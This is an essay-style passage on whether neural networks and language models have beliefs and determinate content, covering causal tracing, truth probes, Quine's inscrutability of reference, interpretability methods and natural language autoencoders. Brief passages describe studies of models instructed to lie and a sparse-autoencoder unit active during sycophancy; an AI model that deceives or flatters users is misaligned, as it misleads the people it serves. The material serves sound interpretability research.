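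Researchers use another influential method, *causal tracing*, to look for where a network stores a fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris". They then corrupted the activity for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stopped producing "Paris", and put back the original activity one piece at a time to see which pieces restored that answer. The pieces that mattered most were those just before the output, as expected, and those in certain middle layers. When the researchers edited a middle layer so that the model produced "Rome" instead, it also began to generate advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

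Later tests counted against describing this as a change of belief. Chalmers reports that the edited model did not mention the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". Edits also depended on particular words, so the model treated "cheese" and "fromage" separately. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was a poor guide to the best layer to edit. The edits may therefore have changed what the model outputs after certain words without changing a stored belief about where the tower is.

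A 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers avoids some of these problems by altering a step in the model's reasoning. The researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found activity that seemed to stand for Texas, which neither the question nor the answer mentions. When they replaced this with activity that stood for California in another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A direct link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not explain this. The later processing seems to take a U.S. state and find its capital, a step that Block's lookup machine lacks.

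### From concepts to propositions and attitudes

The Dallas experiment found states that stand for Texas and California. These are concepts, which are neither true nor false. Researchers often look for concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. In 2024 Anthropic used one with 34 million units on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about a hundred units were active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge.

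Such a unit meets the information and use conditions reasonably well, although other bridges can also activate it. But we can't learn from it what the model takes to be true of the bridge. Some units may not stand for concepts. Chalmers mentions one that is active when the model is being sycophantic, and points out that people can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy.

Researchers can sometimes find whole propositions in a network's internal states. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues gave a network short descriptions of a small imaginary world, such as "The key is in the chest", and trained probes to determine which propositions were true in that world. They could use the probes to check only propositions they had chosen beforehand, because each proposition needed its own training.

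A 2024 method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues builds propositions out of parts. Suppose a text is about where Greg and several other people live. One probe identifies the names and another the countries. Finding *Greg*, *Maria*, *Italy* and *France* doesn't establish who lives where, so a third probe detects how the network links the items. Vectors that belong together share values in a part of the activation space called the *binding subspace*. If the vectors for *Greg* and *Italy* match there, the method outputs the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. It can therefore combine familiar names and countries in new ways, but it covers only the kinds of proposition it was built for. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are an attempt to remove that restriction.

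Decoding "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's internal states doesn't show whether the model believes it, since the model may only be tracking what the text has claimed. Chalmers notes that probing works for belief-like states but doesn't obviously extend to goals, because nobody has an independent list of a model's goals to train the probes on.

### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what it would take to show that a language model has beliefs. We can test a person's beliefs by offering a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, and seeing which they prefer. Language models can't collect the money and may not care about it, but researchers can examine and alter their internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and propose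 four standards for it, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that the state be mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. The requirement comes from the principle of charity in Davidson and Lewis. Lewis asked only that beliefs be reasonable given the believer's evidence, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on much of the internet. Researchers also have to apply the standard to settled facts, because they need to know the right answers.

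In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, with impressive results, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself.

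*Coherence* requires the beliefs to fit together. A model that rates "Paris is in France" as very likely should rate its negation as very unlikely, and rewording a sentence should not change its rating. This standard comes from decision theory as well as from Davidson and Lewis. Researchers can apply it without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities a model gives to the two should add up to one. However, many properties besides belief are coherent, so a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might also meet the standard.

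*Uniformity* requires the model to mark truth in the same way whatever the subject. If a probe works on statements about cities and numbers, we can be more confident in its results on statements about a job applicant. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this standard mainly because it is useful to investigators, and it has no clear source in the older theories of content. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but we would then struggle to read its beliefs. There is some evidence that models are not fully uniform. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction marking truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

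*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Functional-role theorists and interpretationists both require this. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers change its state so that it treats "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend something else, perhaps a newspaper. In practice, it is hard to predict how the model's behavior should change, because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. For example, a liar needs true beliefs as much as an honest person does, but uses them to mislead.

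A state that predicts a model's answers need not be a belief. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models label statements "True" or "False", sometimes under instructions to deceive. The experiment uses linear probes to predict the answer a model gives under those instructions from its activation vectors at every layer, just before it answers. When the instruction is to lie, a successful probe has found what the model is about to say. A better candidate for the model's belief would be a state that stays the same whether the model answers honestly or lies.

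### Scoring the robot, a thermostat and a language model

The table applies all seven conditions to one state in each system. The robot's state is V at 1, read as "Room 2 is blocked". The thermostat's state is the one McCarthy described as the belief that the room is too cold. The language model's state is whatever marks a sentence as true.

| Condition | Delivery robot | Thermostat | Language model |
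|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Partly: reliable after a bump, less so once someone may have moved the crate | Yes, about the air near the sensor | Yes, at least for sentences like those used to train the probe |
| Use (Harding) | Yes: changing V changes the route | Yes: it turns on the heating | Some evidence from altering the state |
| Misrepresentation | Yes: clearing V when the crate has gone speeds up deliveries | Yes: a lamp near the sensor can hide that the room is cold | Yes in principle: it can mark a false sentence as true |
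| Accuracy | High just after a bump | High in normal conditions | High on simple facts, but early probes failed on negations |
| Coherence | Very little: no state for "Room 2 or room 3 is blocked" | Very little: it can't combine its states | Partial |
| Uniformity | Partial: the same code for all four rooms, but not for position or battery | Trivial: it has only one subject | Partial: the direction can vary with the type of statement |
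| Use as a belief | Very little: V affects one kind of choice | Very little: one fixed response | Some evidence, mainly from true-or-false questions |

The thermostat does well on Harding's conditions but badly on most of the standards for belief, which explains part of the disagreement between McCarthy and Searle. A thermostat has a state that represents the temperature, in the thin sense that engineers need, but it can do very little with that state.

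The language model's scores are the least certain, because much of the evidence comes from models far weaker than current ones and a poor result may be due to the probe. Newer models may also be more coherent. But good answers from a newer model would not by themselves improve its scores for use, which depend on what happens when researchers alter the state.

The scores also depend on which content we test. If we read V at 1 as "The switch closed within the last ten minutes, just after strip *b*", the robot scores higher on information and accuracy, and the same intervention still changes its route.

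## Whether more than one translation can be right

The engineers know everything about the delivery robot's wiring, but they can still read register V as either "Room 2 is blocked" or "The switch closed within the last ten minutes, just after strip *b*". V is false in different cases under the two readings, so a theory of content that accounts for error could let the engineers choose between them. But Quine thought that some rival translations have the same truth values in every case and differ only in what the words refer to, and a theory of error would not help with those.

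### Shifting every room by one

Suppose the engineers settle on "Room 2 is blocked" as the translation of V, translate the other registers in the same style, and split each sentence into a name and a predicate. A second translator then makes each room name refer to the next room on the loop, so "room 1" refers to room 2, and so on around to "room 4", which refers to room 1.

This change alone would make the translation wrong, because the crate is in room 2, not room 3. So the second translator shifts every predicate to match. For example, "is blocked" now applies to a room if the room before it contains an obstacle. The table compares the two schemes just after the robot has hit the crate and driven back to room 4. The robot has registers for the first four sentences, and a slightly more complex robot could have states for the rest.

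| Sentence | Engineers' scheme | Shifted scheme | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Room 2 is blocked" | Room 2 contains an obstacle | The room before room 3 contains an obstacle | True |
| "Room 3 is blocked" | Room 3 contains an obstacle | The room before room 4 contains an obstacle | False |
| "The robot is in room 4" | The robot is in room 4 | The robot is in the room before room 1 | True |
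| "The robot is in room 1" | The robot is in room 1 | The robot is in the room before room 2 | False |
| "Room 1 has the charging plate" | Room 1 contains the plate | The room before room 2 contains the plate | True |
| "Some room is blocked" | Some room contains an obstacle | Some room comes just after one that contains an obstacle | True |
| "Every room is blocked" | Every room contains an obstacle | Every room comes just after one that contains an obstacle | False |

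Moving the crate changes the truth values in the same way on both schemes. After a porter takes it away, V at 1 is false on both, so the robot's mistakes are also the same on both.

The same trick works on any language. Let *f* be the shift. If a name *a* used to refer to the object *r*(*a*), it now refers to *f*(*r*(*a*)). If a predicate F used to apply to the objects in a set *S*, it now applies to the objects *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*. Because *f* never sends two objects to the same place:

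*f*(*r*(*a*)) is in the new set if and only if *r*(*a*) is in *S*

Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not" and "and". Sentences with "some" and "every" keep theirs because *f* covers all the rooms.

The argument shows that the truth values of whole sentences, even in every possible situation, don't determine what the names in them refer to, but not that whole sentences have rival translations. In each row, the two schemes describe the same arrangement of rooms, crate and robot, so a porter could use either one to find the crate. Something other than truth values might still determine reference. The argument also applies only once the translator has found names and predicates, and it is doubtful that V, a single register with no parts, contains any. It would apply better to a neural network that used one pattern for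 room 2 in many different thoughts.

### Proxy functions and Putnam's argument

Quine called a mapping like *f* a *proxy function*, which he defined as "any explicit one-to-one transformation" over the objects we take to exist (quoted in Reynolds, *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*). By "explicit", he meant that if we can specify an object, we can also specify its proxy. He introduced these functions in a 1964 paper on mathematics, where incompatible definitions of the numbers can work equally well, and later applied them to ordinary objects.

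The proxies can be strange. In an example from the course handout *Ontological relativity II* (2019), each thing's proxy is the whole world minus that thing. "Harry" then refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" applies to the world minus something tall. So "Harry is tall" is still true if Harry is tall.

Quine concluded that we can say what a word refers to only relative to a way of translating it into some background language, a view he called *ontological relativity*. González Hernández (2024), in *La inescrutabilidad de la referencia y su carácter restrictivo*, explains that Davidson agreed in 1979 that reference is inscrutable, but denied that this supports ontological relativity.

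Hilary Putnam gave a different example in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" without touching the words "is on":

- In situations where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.
- In situations where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cats and "mat" to mats.
- In all other situations, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks.

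The sentence is still true in the first two kinds of situation and still false in the third, since no cherry is on a quark. The actual world is of the first kind, so on this scheme our word "cat" refers to cherries.

Putnam used reinterpretation to attack the view that even an ideal theory might be false. This is his *model-theoretic argument*:

1. Suppose a theory is consistent and passes every test that anyone could make.
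2. By a theorem of logic, some collection of objects makes a consistent theory true, and we can choose a collection of the same size as the world (if the world is infinite).
3. Pair the objects in the collection with the objects in the world, one to one.
4. Let the theory's words refer to the paired objects in the world. The theory is now true.

Someone who says that the theory might still be false has to explain why this interpretation is the wrong one.

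The argument damages a theory of content more than the shifted rooms do, because it can remove errors. A translator could say that "is blocked" applies to a room whenever the matching register is at 1. V would then always be true, however many crates the porters moved. If nothing rules this out, the robot can't misrepresent anything.

### Causes and natural properties

The obvious reply is that words and registers have causal links to particular things. Strip *b* and the crate that closed the switch were both in room 2. On the shifted scheme, "room 2" refers to room 3, which had nothing to do with setting V. Teleological theories also rule out the shift. If V spread because it prevented collisions, the collisions it prevented would have been in room 2.

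Putnam expected this reply. He said that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, and that we can reinterpret its words along with the rest. If "causes" shifts too, then "The use of 'room 2' is caused by room 2" is also true on the shifted scheme. David Lewis and Michael Devitt answered that this misreads the causal theory. On their view, an interpretation has to respect the causal links themselves, not just make sentences about them come out true. This answer seems right for the delivery robot. It has no word for causation, and the current that sets V runs from the switch whatever anyone means by "causes".

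Causal links help much less with Quine's original alternatives, because a crate in room 2 is also in a ten-minute stage of room 2. Egan made the same point about cows, and Daniel Weiskopf agreed with her in the discussion on Gualtiero's blog. He thought the only way forward was to make very strong assumptions about which properties can enter into the relations that fix content, and he doubted a naturalist could make them.

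Eric Thomson suggested in the same discussion that brain research could help. The visual system seems to track individual objects, and people with a disorder called simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time. Researchers could look for a mechanism that has one active unit when the parts of a rabbit move together and two when they separate, which would be good evidence that the system counts rabbits and not rabbit parts. Josh Weisberg doubted that vision makes distinctions as fine as Quine's. A unit that responds once to a rabbit also responds once to a rabbit stage, so Thomson's test could rule out only some of the alternatives.

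Lewis supplied the kind of assumption Weiskopf had in mind. In papers from 1983 and 1984, he argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, because the things that have them really resemble each other. Having a certain electric charge is a highly natural property, while being green if examined before 2100 and blue otherwise is not. Lewis thought that natural properties are better candidates for what our words mean, so the best interpretation is the one that best combines naturalness with fit to what speakers say and do.

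For the robot, "contains an obstacle" is more natural than "comes just after a room that contains an obstacle", which needs a longer definition on Lewis's account. "Contains an obstacle, or is empty while V is at 1" is even less natural, because it groups rooms that have nothing in common except the robot's mistake. A translator who prefers natural readings can therefore count the robot as mistaken instead of accepting whatever reading makes it right.

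Lewis's appeal to natural properties requires an objective ranking of properties, and Quine would have denied that there is one. It is also hard to apply to neural networks, because people can easily confuse what is natural in Lewis's sense with what is natural for people. For example, researchers first described the Othello network as representing discs as black or white, but it turned out to track whether each disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

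### Rotating a vector

Activation vectors raise a similar problem. Suppose a small network steers a robot with vectors of two numbers. The first number is 1 if the next room is blocked and −1 if it is clear. The second is 1 if the room is dark and −1 if it is light. The network multiplies the two numbers by the weights (1, 0), adds the results, and turns the robot back if the total is positive.

Now we build a second network by rotating every vector about 53 degrees:

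(*x*, *y*) becomes (0.6*x* − 0.8*y*, 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*)

We rotate the weights in the same way, so (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8).

| Next room | Original vector | Original output | Rotated vector | Output with rotated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked and dark | (1, 1) | 1 | (−0.2, 1.4) | −0.12 + 1.12 = 1 |
| Blocked and light | (1, −1) | 1 | (1.4, 0.2) | 0.84 + 0.16 = 1 |
| Clear and dark | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1.4, −0.2) | −0.84 − 0.16 = −1 |
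| Clear and light | (−1, −1) | −1 | (0.2, −1.4) | 0.12 − 1.12 = −1 |

The two networks behave identically. In the original, the first number means *blocked*, if it means anything, but in the rotated network neither number means *blocked*, because each mixes the obstacle with the lighting. A researcher who labelled single numbers would therefore describe the networks very differently, while one who trained a linear probe would find the same property in both, along a different direction in each.

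The rotation argument differs slightly from the permutation argument, in which two translators disagreed about one robot. Rotation involves two networks, and anyone who looks inside them can tell them apart. It shows that behaviour doesn't settle what the individual numbers stand for, but not that the internal evidence also leaves this open.

Most networks also contain steps that treat each number separately, and these steps can make a rotation change the output. Suppose both networks replace negative numbers with 0 before applying the weights. For a blocked, dark room, the original network still outputs 1, but the rotated vector becomes (0, 1.4) and the rotated network outputs 1.12. In such networks, there is more reason to treat single numbers as the units to translate.

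A rotation leaves the distances between vectors unchanged. The vectors for "blocked and dark" and "blocked and light" are 2 apart in both networks. Perhaps a translator should ignore the numbers in the vectors and compare the distances between them.

### Matching networks by their distances

Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell proposed such a comparison in 1998. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, repeats their example of two networks that represent the same three things, A, B and C. One network has a single internal unit, with activity 0 for A, 50 for B and 100 for C. The other has two units, with activity (0, 0) for A, (30, 30) for B and (80, 0) for C. We can't compare one number with two, but we can compare distances:

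| Pair | Distance in the first network | Distance in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 42 |
| A and C | 100 | 80 |
| B and C | 50 | 58 |

The correlation between these lists of distances is about 0.91, so the networks arrange the three things in much the same way.

Laakso and Cottrell then trained real networks to sort colours into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, using several colour encodings and between one and ten internal units. The distances correlated highly across the networks. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) brought a similar method to neuroscience, where nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which part of a brain recording.

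Paul Churchland used the colour results to defend his theory that a state's content depends largely on its position among the system's other states. He proposed that two networks have the same concepts if we can rotate, shift or reflect one network's states so that they coincide with the other's corresponding states. He thought this answered the objection from holism, because two brains can have different numbers of neurons and still match in this way.

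Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had answered the wrong question, because a match between brain states is not automatically a match in content. The axes in Laakso and Cottrell's networks measure the activity of neurons, whereas the axes of a space of meanings would measure properties such as hardness. They imagine one person who classifies things only by hardness, colour and weight, and another who also classifies them by how animate they are and thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. The two agree about rocks on all three shared scales, but it seems wrong to conclude that they have similar concepts of a rock.

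Churchland also allowed causal links to the world to help fix content. Fodor and Lepore asked why such links shouldn't then fix content on their own, so that a state is about dogs because dogs cause it, wherever it lies in the space. They also doubted that similarity is enough for translation. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a manual that confused the two would mistranslate claims about who has died.

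Calvo Garzon raised a more Quinean difficulty with a thought experiment about four networks that learn to process sentences. One learns a foreign language with words for "white", "rabbit" and "cat". Another learns English sentences such as "There is a white rabbit". A third learns sentences about undetached parts that make up 99 per cent of a rabbit or a cat. In the third network, "white" combines with the words for rabbit parts and cat parts just as it combines with "rabbit" and "cat" in ordinary English, so its states should match the foreign network's as closely as the English network's states do. The fourth network learns about parts of white rabbits but whole white cats, and this uneven treatment should produce a mismatch.

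If this is right, the shape of a network's states can rule out some perverse translations but not those that are uniformly perverse. Churchland suggested privately that the extra words in the third network would put kinks in its paths from state to state. Calvo Garzon replied that English speakers can also talk about 99 per cent of a rabbit, so a network trained on all of English would have the same words. He presented his argument as a prediction and hoped to test it by training the networks.

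The method also has practical problems. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* criticizes the literature for its many competing measures of similarity. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that comparing complex systems by the geometry of their responses can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism.

### Translation without paired texts

Laakso and Cottrell needed to know which state in one network corresponded to which state in the other. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed that requirement for *embeddings*, the vectors that a model computes for whole pieces of text. Different models usually give the same text completely different vectors. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to turn one model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

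The translator was trained on a million vectors from each of two models, with each model's vectors computed from a different set of texts. It had to meet three requirements at once. Translated vectors had to be hard to tell apart from the second model's real vectors. A vector translated into the second model's space and back had to end up close to where it started. Vectors that were close together before translation had to stay close together afterwards.

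The researchers then tested the method on new texts, in batches of 8,192. Depending on the models, 82 to 100 per cent of the translated vectors were closer to the right vector than to any other in the batch. Guessing would almost never succeed. The method did worse on medical records, with success rates from 1 to 100 per cent, and on CLIP, a model trained partly on pictures, where the best rate was 72 per cent and some were close to zero. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several runs.

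This is about as close as anyone has come to radical translation between machines. For many pairs of text models, the arrangement of the vectors was enough to find the right match without a dictionary or a bilingual speaker. An investigator who can feed English to the second model can also recover some of the meaning of the first model's vectors. For some pairs, the translated vectors revealed information from 80 per cent of a sample of emails.

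Both models had learned from human writing, though, and the investigators knew that the texts were in English. The method also matches whole texts, and a text about rabbits is equally a text about rabbit stages, so we can't tell from a correct match which of these either model represents.

### Digits from connections alone

The less symmetrical a structure is, the more it narrows the choice of translation. Suppose a stranger has the delivery robot's table and a plan of the building, but doesn't know which strip is in which room. There are 24 ways to pair registers U, V, W and X with the four rooms. U must go with room 1, because a low battery resets it and the charger is there. W must go with room 3, because the robot avoids each room by turning round two rooms away. But the stranger can't tell V from X, because swapping them, along with the values 1 and 3 of Y, leaves the table unchanged.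 That leaves two possible pairings, and the stranger would have to look at the strips to choose between them.

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, ran a similar test on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tried to work out which digit each one stood for, using only the connections leading into them:

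1. For each pair of output neurons, calculate how similar their incoming weights are.
2. Average these similarities over five other networks whose neurons have known labels.
3. Try all 3,628,800 ways of ordering the shuffled neurons, and keep the order that best fits the average.

The method was right 38 per cent of the time for networks with standard training, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It was right every time for networks trained with *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. The two kinds of network recognised digits almost equally well, so a network's performance on the task doesn't indicate how distinctive its structure is.

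The method needs several neurons. When Lässig used only two, accuracy was no better than chance, because the one similarity between them is the same in either order. The stranger can't tell V from X for the same reason.

A critic might say that the labels come from the five reference networks, not from the structure. Lässig replies that the method, unlike an arbitrary code, discovers patterns already in the networks, and that it also works across networks with different numbers of internal neurons. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the assignment is mere convention, but someone still had to know which pattern goes with sevens. Without the reference networks or some contact with digits, an investigator would learn only that the neuron has a distinctive place among the ten. Lässig acknowledges that the results depend on context, including the kind of network and the data, but thinks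 a decoder trained on many networks could infer much of that context too.

### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find the algorithm that a network is running. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that this is possible because networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract. A reader might naturally expect one such explanation for each thing a network does.

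Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether more than one translation can be right on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A system could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is true, and accept either.

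The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each part as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 perfectly fitting interpretations per part. They also worked in reverse, starting from two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network where each could be running. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 ways. These passed a causal test, in which changing a step of the algorithm had the same effect as changing the matching neurons.

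Increasing the size of the internal layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

These numbers need some care because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the 85 parts overlap. Stricter tests might eliminate some explanations, for example by requiring an account of what the remaining neurons are doing. The choice would then be underdetermined by current tests, but not indeterminate in Quine's sense. Méloux and colleagues also note that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is only to predict and control the network. They leave open whether the problem is as bad in large language models, but they think that anyone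 who expects it to disappear should explain why.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a problem with the causal test. To apply it, researchers need a map from the network's activation vectors to the steps of an algorithm. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any map is allowed, every algorithm fits every network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs put the network into different internal states. A map can then recover the input from the state and match the state to the algorithm's step for that input.

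An experiment with a task about names showed that this can happen in practice. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and a language model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm records whether the names come in the same order the second time or in reverse, and picks a name accordingly. With a powerful enough map between the algorithm and the models' internal states, the algorithm fitted language models perfectly even when they had random weights and couldn't do the task.

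Sutter and colleagues' proof resembles Putnam's argument that a rock runs any program, but it uses a complicated map where Putnam used labels for the rock's states. Chalmers replied to Putnam that the system must also have the right causal connections in circumstances that don't arise. The new proof shows that a causal test is not enough unless we also limit how complicated the map may be. One such limit is to allow only linear maps, which came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. But some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set the limit. Their proof also shows only that a suitable map exists, and a map learned from limited examples might still fail on new ones.

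### When two interpretations are the same

Some of these rival explanations may differ only in wording. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for this, which treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A researcher can therefore ask whether two networks share an interpretation without first finding out what it is.

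One method for comparing two networks, M and N, makes variants of M by altering parts that don't affect how M performs the task, so the variants should have the same interpretation as M. It then checks whether M's internal states are more similar to a variant's than to N's. Two sets of states count as similar if a linear map can turn each into the other. The method repeats the comparison starting from N. If a network is usually closer to its own variants than to the other network, M and N probably work differently. If each network is about as close to the other as to its own variants, M and N probably work in the same way, and the method gives them a score close to 1.

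Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task and made a hundred networks for each. Four algorithms sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, but pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

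They then used a task like the one about Juana and Kristi to compare two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Earlier research had found that the two families solve the task differently. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

Under this proposal, some of the multiplicity is harmless. A rotated network differs from its original in every number, but a linear map turns one into the other, so the method treats them as equivalent. The proposal still needs limits on which maps are allowed. Sun and Toneva accept that if any map is allowed, a sufficiently crude interpretation fits every network with the right outputs. What counts as equivalent also depends on how detailed an interpretation the researcher wants.

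Equivalence in this sense can't settle what a state refers to. Any robot that implements the engineers' scheme also implements the shifted one, because both schemes require the same wiring. Quine would say this leaves nothing to disagree about. A causal theorist would say that V is about room 2 and not room 3, because of where the strips and the crate are.

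## Machines trained to translate internal states into English

Even a perfect match between two networks would not provide an English description of what their states are about, so researchers have trained machines to translate the states into English. Several of these translators score well on their makers' tests, but it is less clear whether a high score shows that the English is correct.

### Matching the beliefs that messages produce

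*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies pairs of neural networks that learn to cooperate in games by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, each network steers a car through an intersection without seeing the other car. Nobody designed the code the networks use to avoid a crash. A car might be sending its exact position at every step, or only signalling when it enters and leaves the intersection.

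Translation programs usually learn from texts that exist in both languages. No such texts existed for the networks' messages, so the researchers had only the networks' games and nearly 400 games in which people typed messages to each other. Like Quine's linguist, they had to work from the situations in which the networks and the people used their messages.

They could have paired each list of numbers with whatever people most often typed in the same situation. But people and networks may choose to mention different things. Andreas and colleagues instead counted two messages as having the same meaning if they would give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Let β(*z*, *x*) be the probabilities that a rational listener in situation *x* would assign to the speaker's possible situations after receiving message *z*. The mismatch between *z* and a proposed translation *z*′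 is:

*q*(*z*, *z*′) = average of D(β(*z*, *x*) ‖ β(*z*′, *x*))

The average covers the situations in which speakers are likely to use the messages. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical beliefs and grows as they differ. Suppose a certain vector should lead a listener to believe there is an 80 per cent chance that the other car is in the intersection, a 10 per cent chance that it hasn't arrived and a 10 per cent chance that it has left. If "going in" would produce 70, 20 and 10 per cent for the same three possibilities, D is about 0.04. If "done" would produce 15, 5 and 80 per cent, D is about 1.2, so "going in" is the better translation.

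Matching what listeners do, rather than what they believe, would sometimes give a different translation. Suppose one language has a word for hexagons, while another can only describe a shape as having few sides or many. The listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. The hexagon is large, but in this game only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. A translator who cared only about the lever would therefore translate "hexagon" as "few", even though a hexagon counts as having many sides. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks. They also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mismatch in beliefs is at most *D*, a rational listener loses at most √(2*D*) in reward on average.

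In tests of the translations, a listener received a translated message and two situations, and had to pick the one the speaker had been in. In the driving game, a simulated human listener was right 57 per cent of the time about the networks' messages, and a network was right 61 per cent of the time about people's messages. Pairing messages by how often they occurred in the same situations scored 45 per cent in both directions, which is worse than guessing. Two networks using their own code scored 85 per cent. The translation method did better in simpler games about colours and birds.

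The driving results are modest, and the method could only choose among phrases that people had already typed. It also needs people in the same situations as the networks, and no human speaker is in a situation comparable to that of a vector in the middle of a language model.

### Asking a model about a vector

Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about a vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alexander Pan and colleagues collected training examples. They told a model, for instance, to bring quantum mechanics into its next answer. They then recorded its activation vectors and wrote questions whose answers they knew from the instruction. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues named models trained this way *activation oracles* and found that these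 models answered better if they had first learned to reconstruct text from vectors.

Researchers can train an oracle only where they already know the answers, so they can't be sure that it does as well elsewhere. The question can also suggest an answer. If someone asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could change the scores by 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

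### A round trip through English

The *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, needs neither questions nor known answers. It works with three copies of one language model:

1. The target model, which training leaves unchanged, reads some text. Researchers record its activation vector *h* at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The *verbalizer* receives *h* in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a few short passages of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this text *z* an explanation.
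3. The *reconstructor*, a copy that stops at the same layer, reads only the explanation and produces a vector.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to bring this vector closer to *h*.

The quantity that training reduces is the *reconstruction loss*, the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Here AR is the reconstructor. The researchers report results as the *fraction of variance explained*, which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average vector *h̄*:

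FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that does no better than the average.

The imaginary network that read about doors can serve as an example. Its vector was (0.9, −1.3, 0.2) for a blocked door and (0.9, 1.1, 0.2) for an open one, so the average is (0.9, −0.1, 0.2). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 1.2² = 1.44 each time. Suppose the reconstructor produces (0.9, −0.7, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) instead. The squared error falls to 0.36, and the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.36/1.44 = 0.75. (Real autoencoders first scale all vectors to the same length, which this example skips.)

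The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, which writes nonsense when given an activation vector in place of a word because it has never processed one as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the vectors, and the reconstructor to produce the vectors from the lists. After this initial training, the two models usually explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the vectors. Training them together raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

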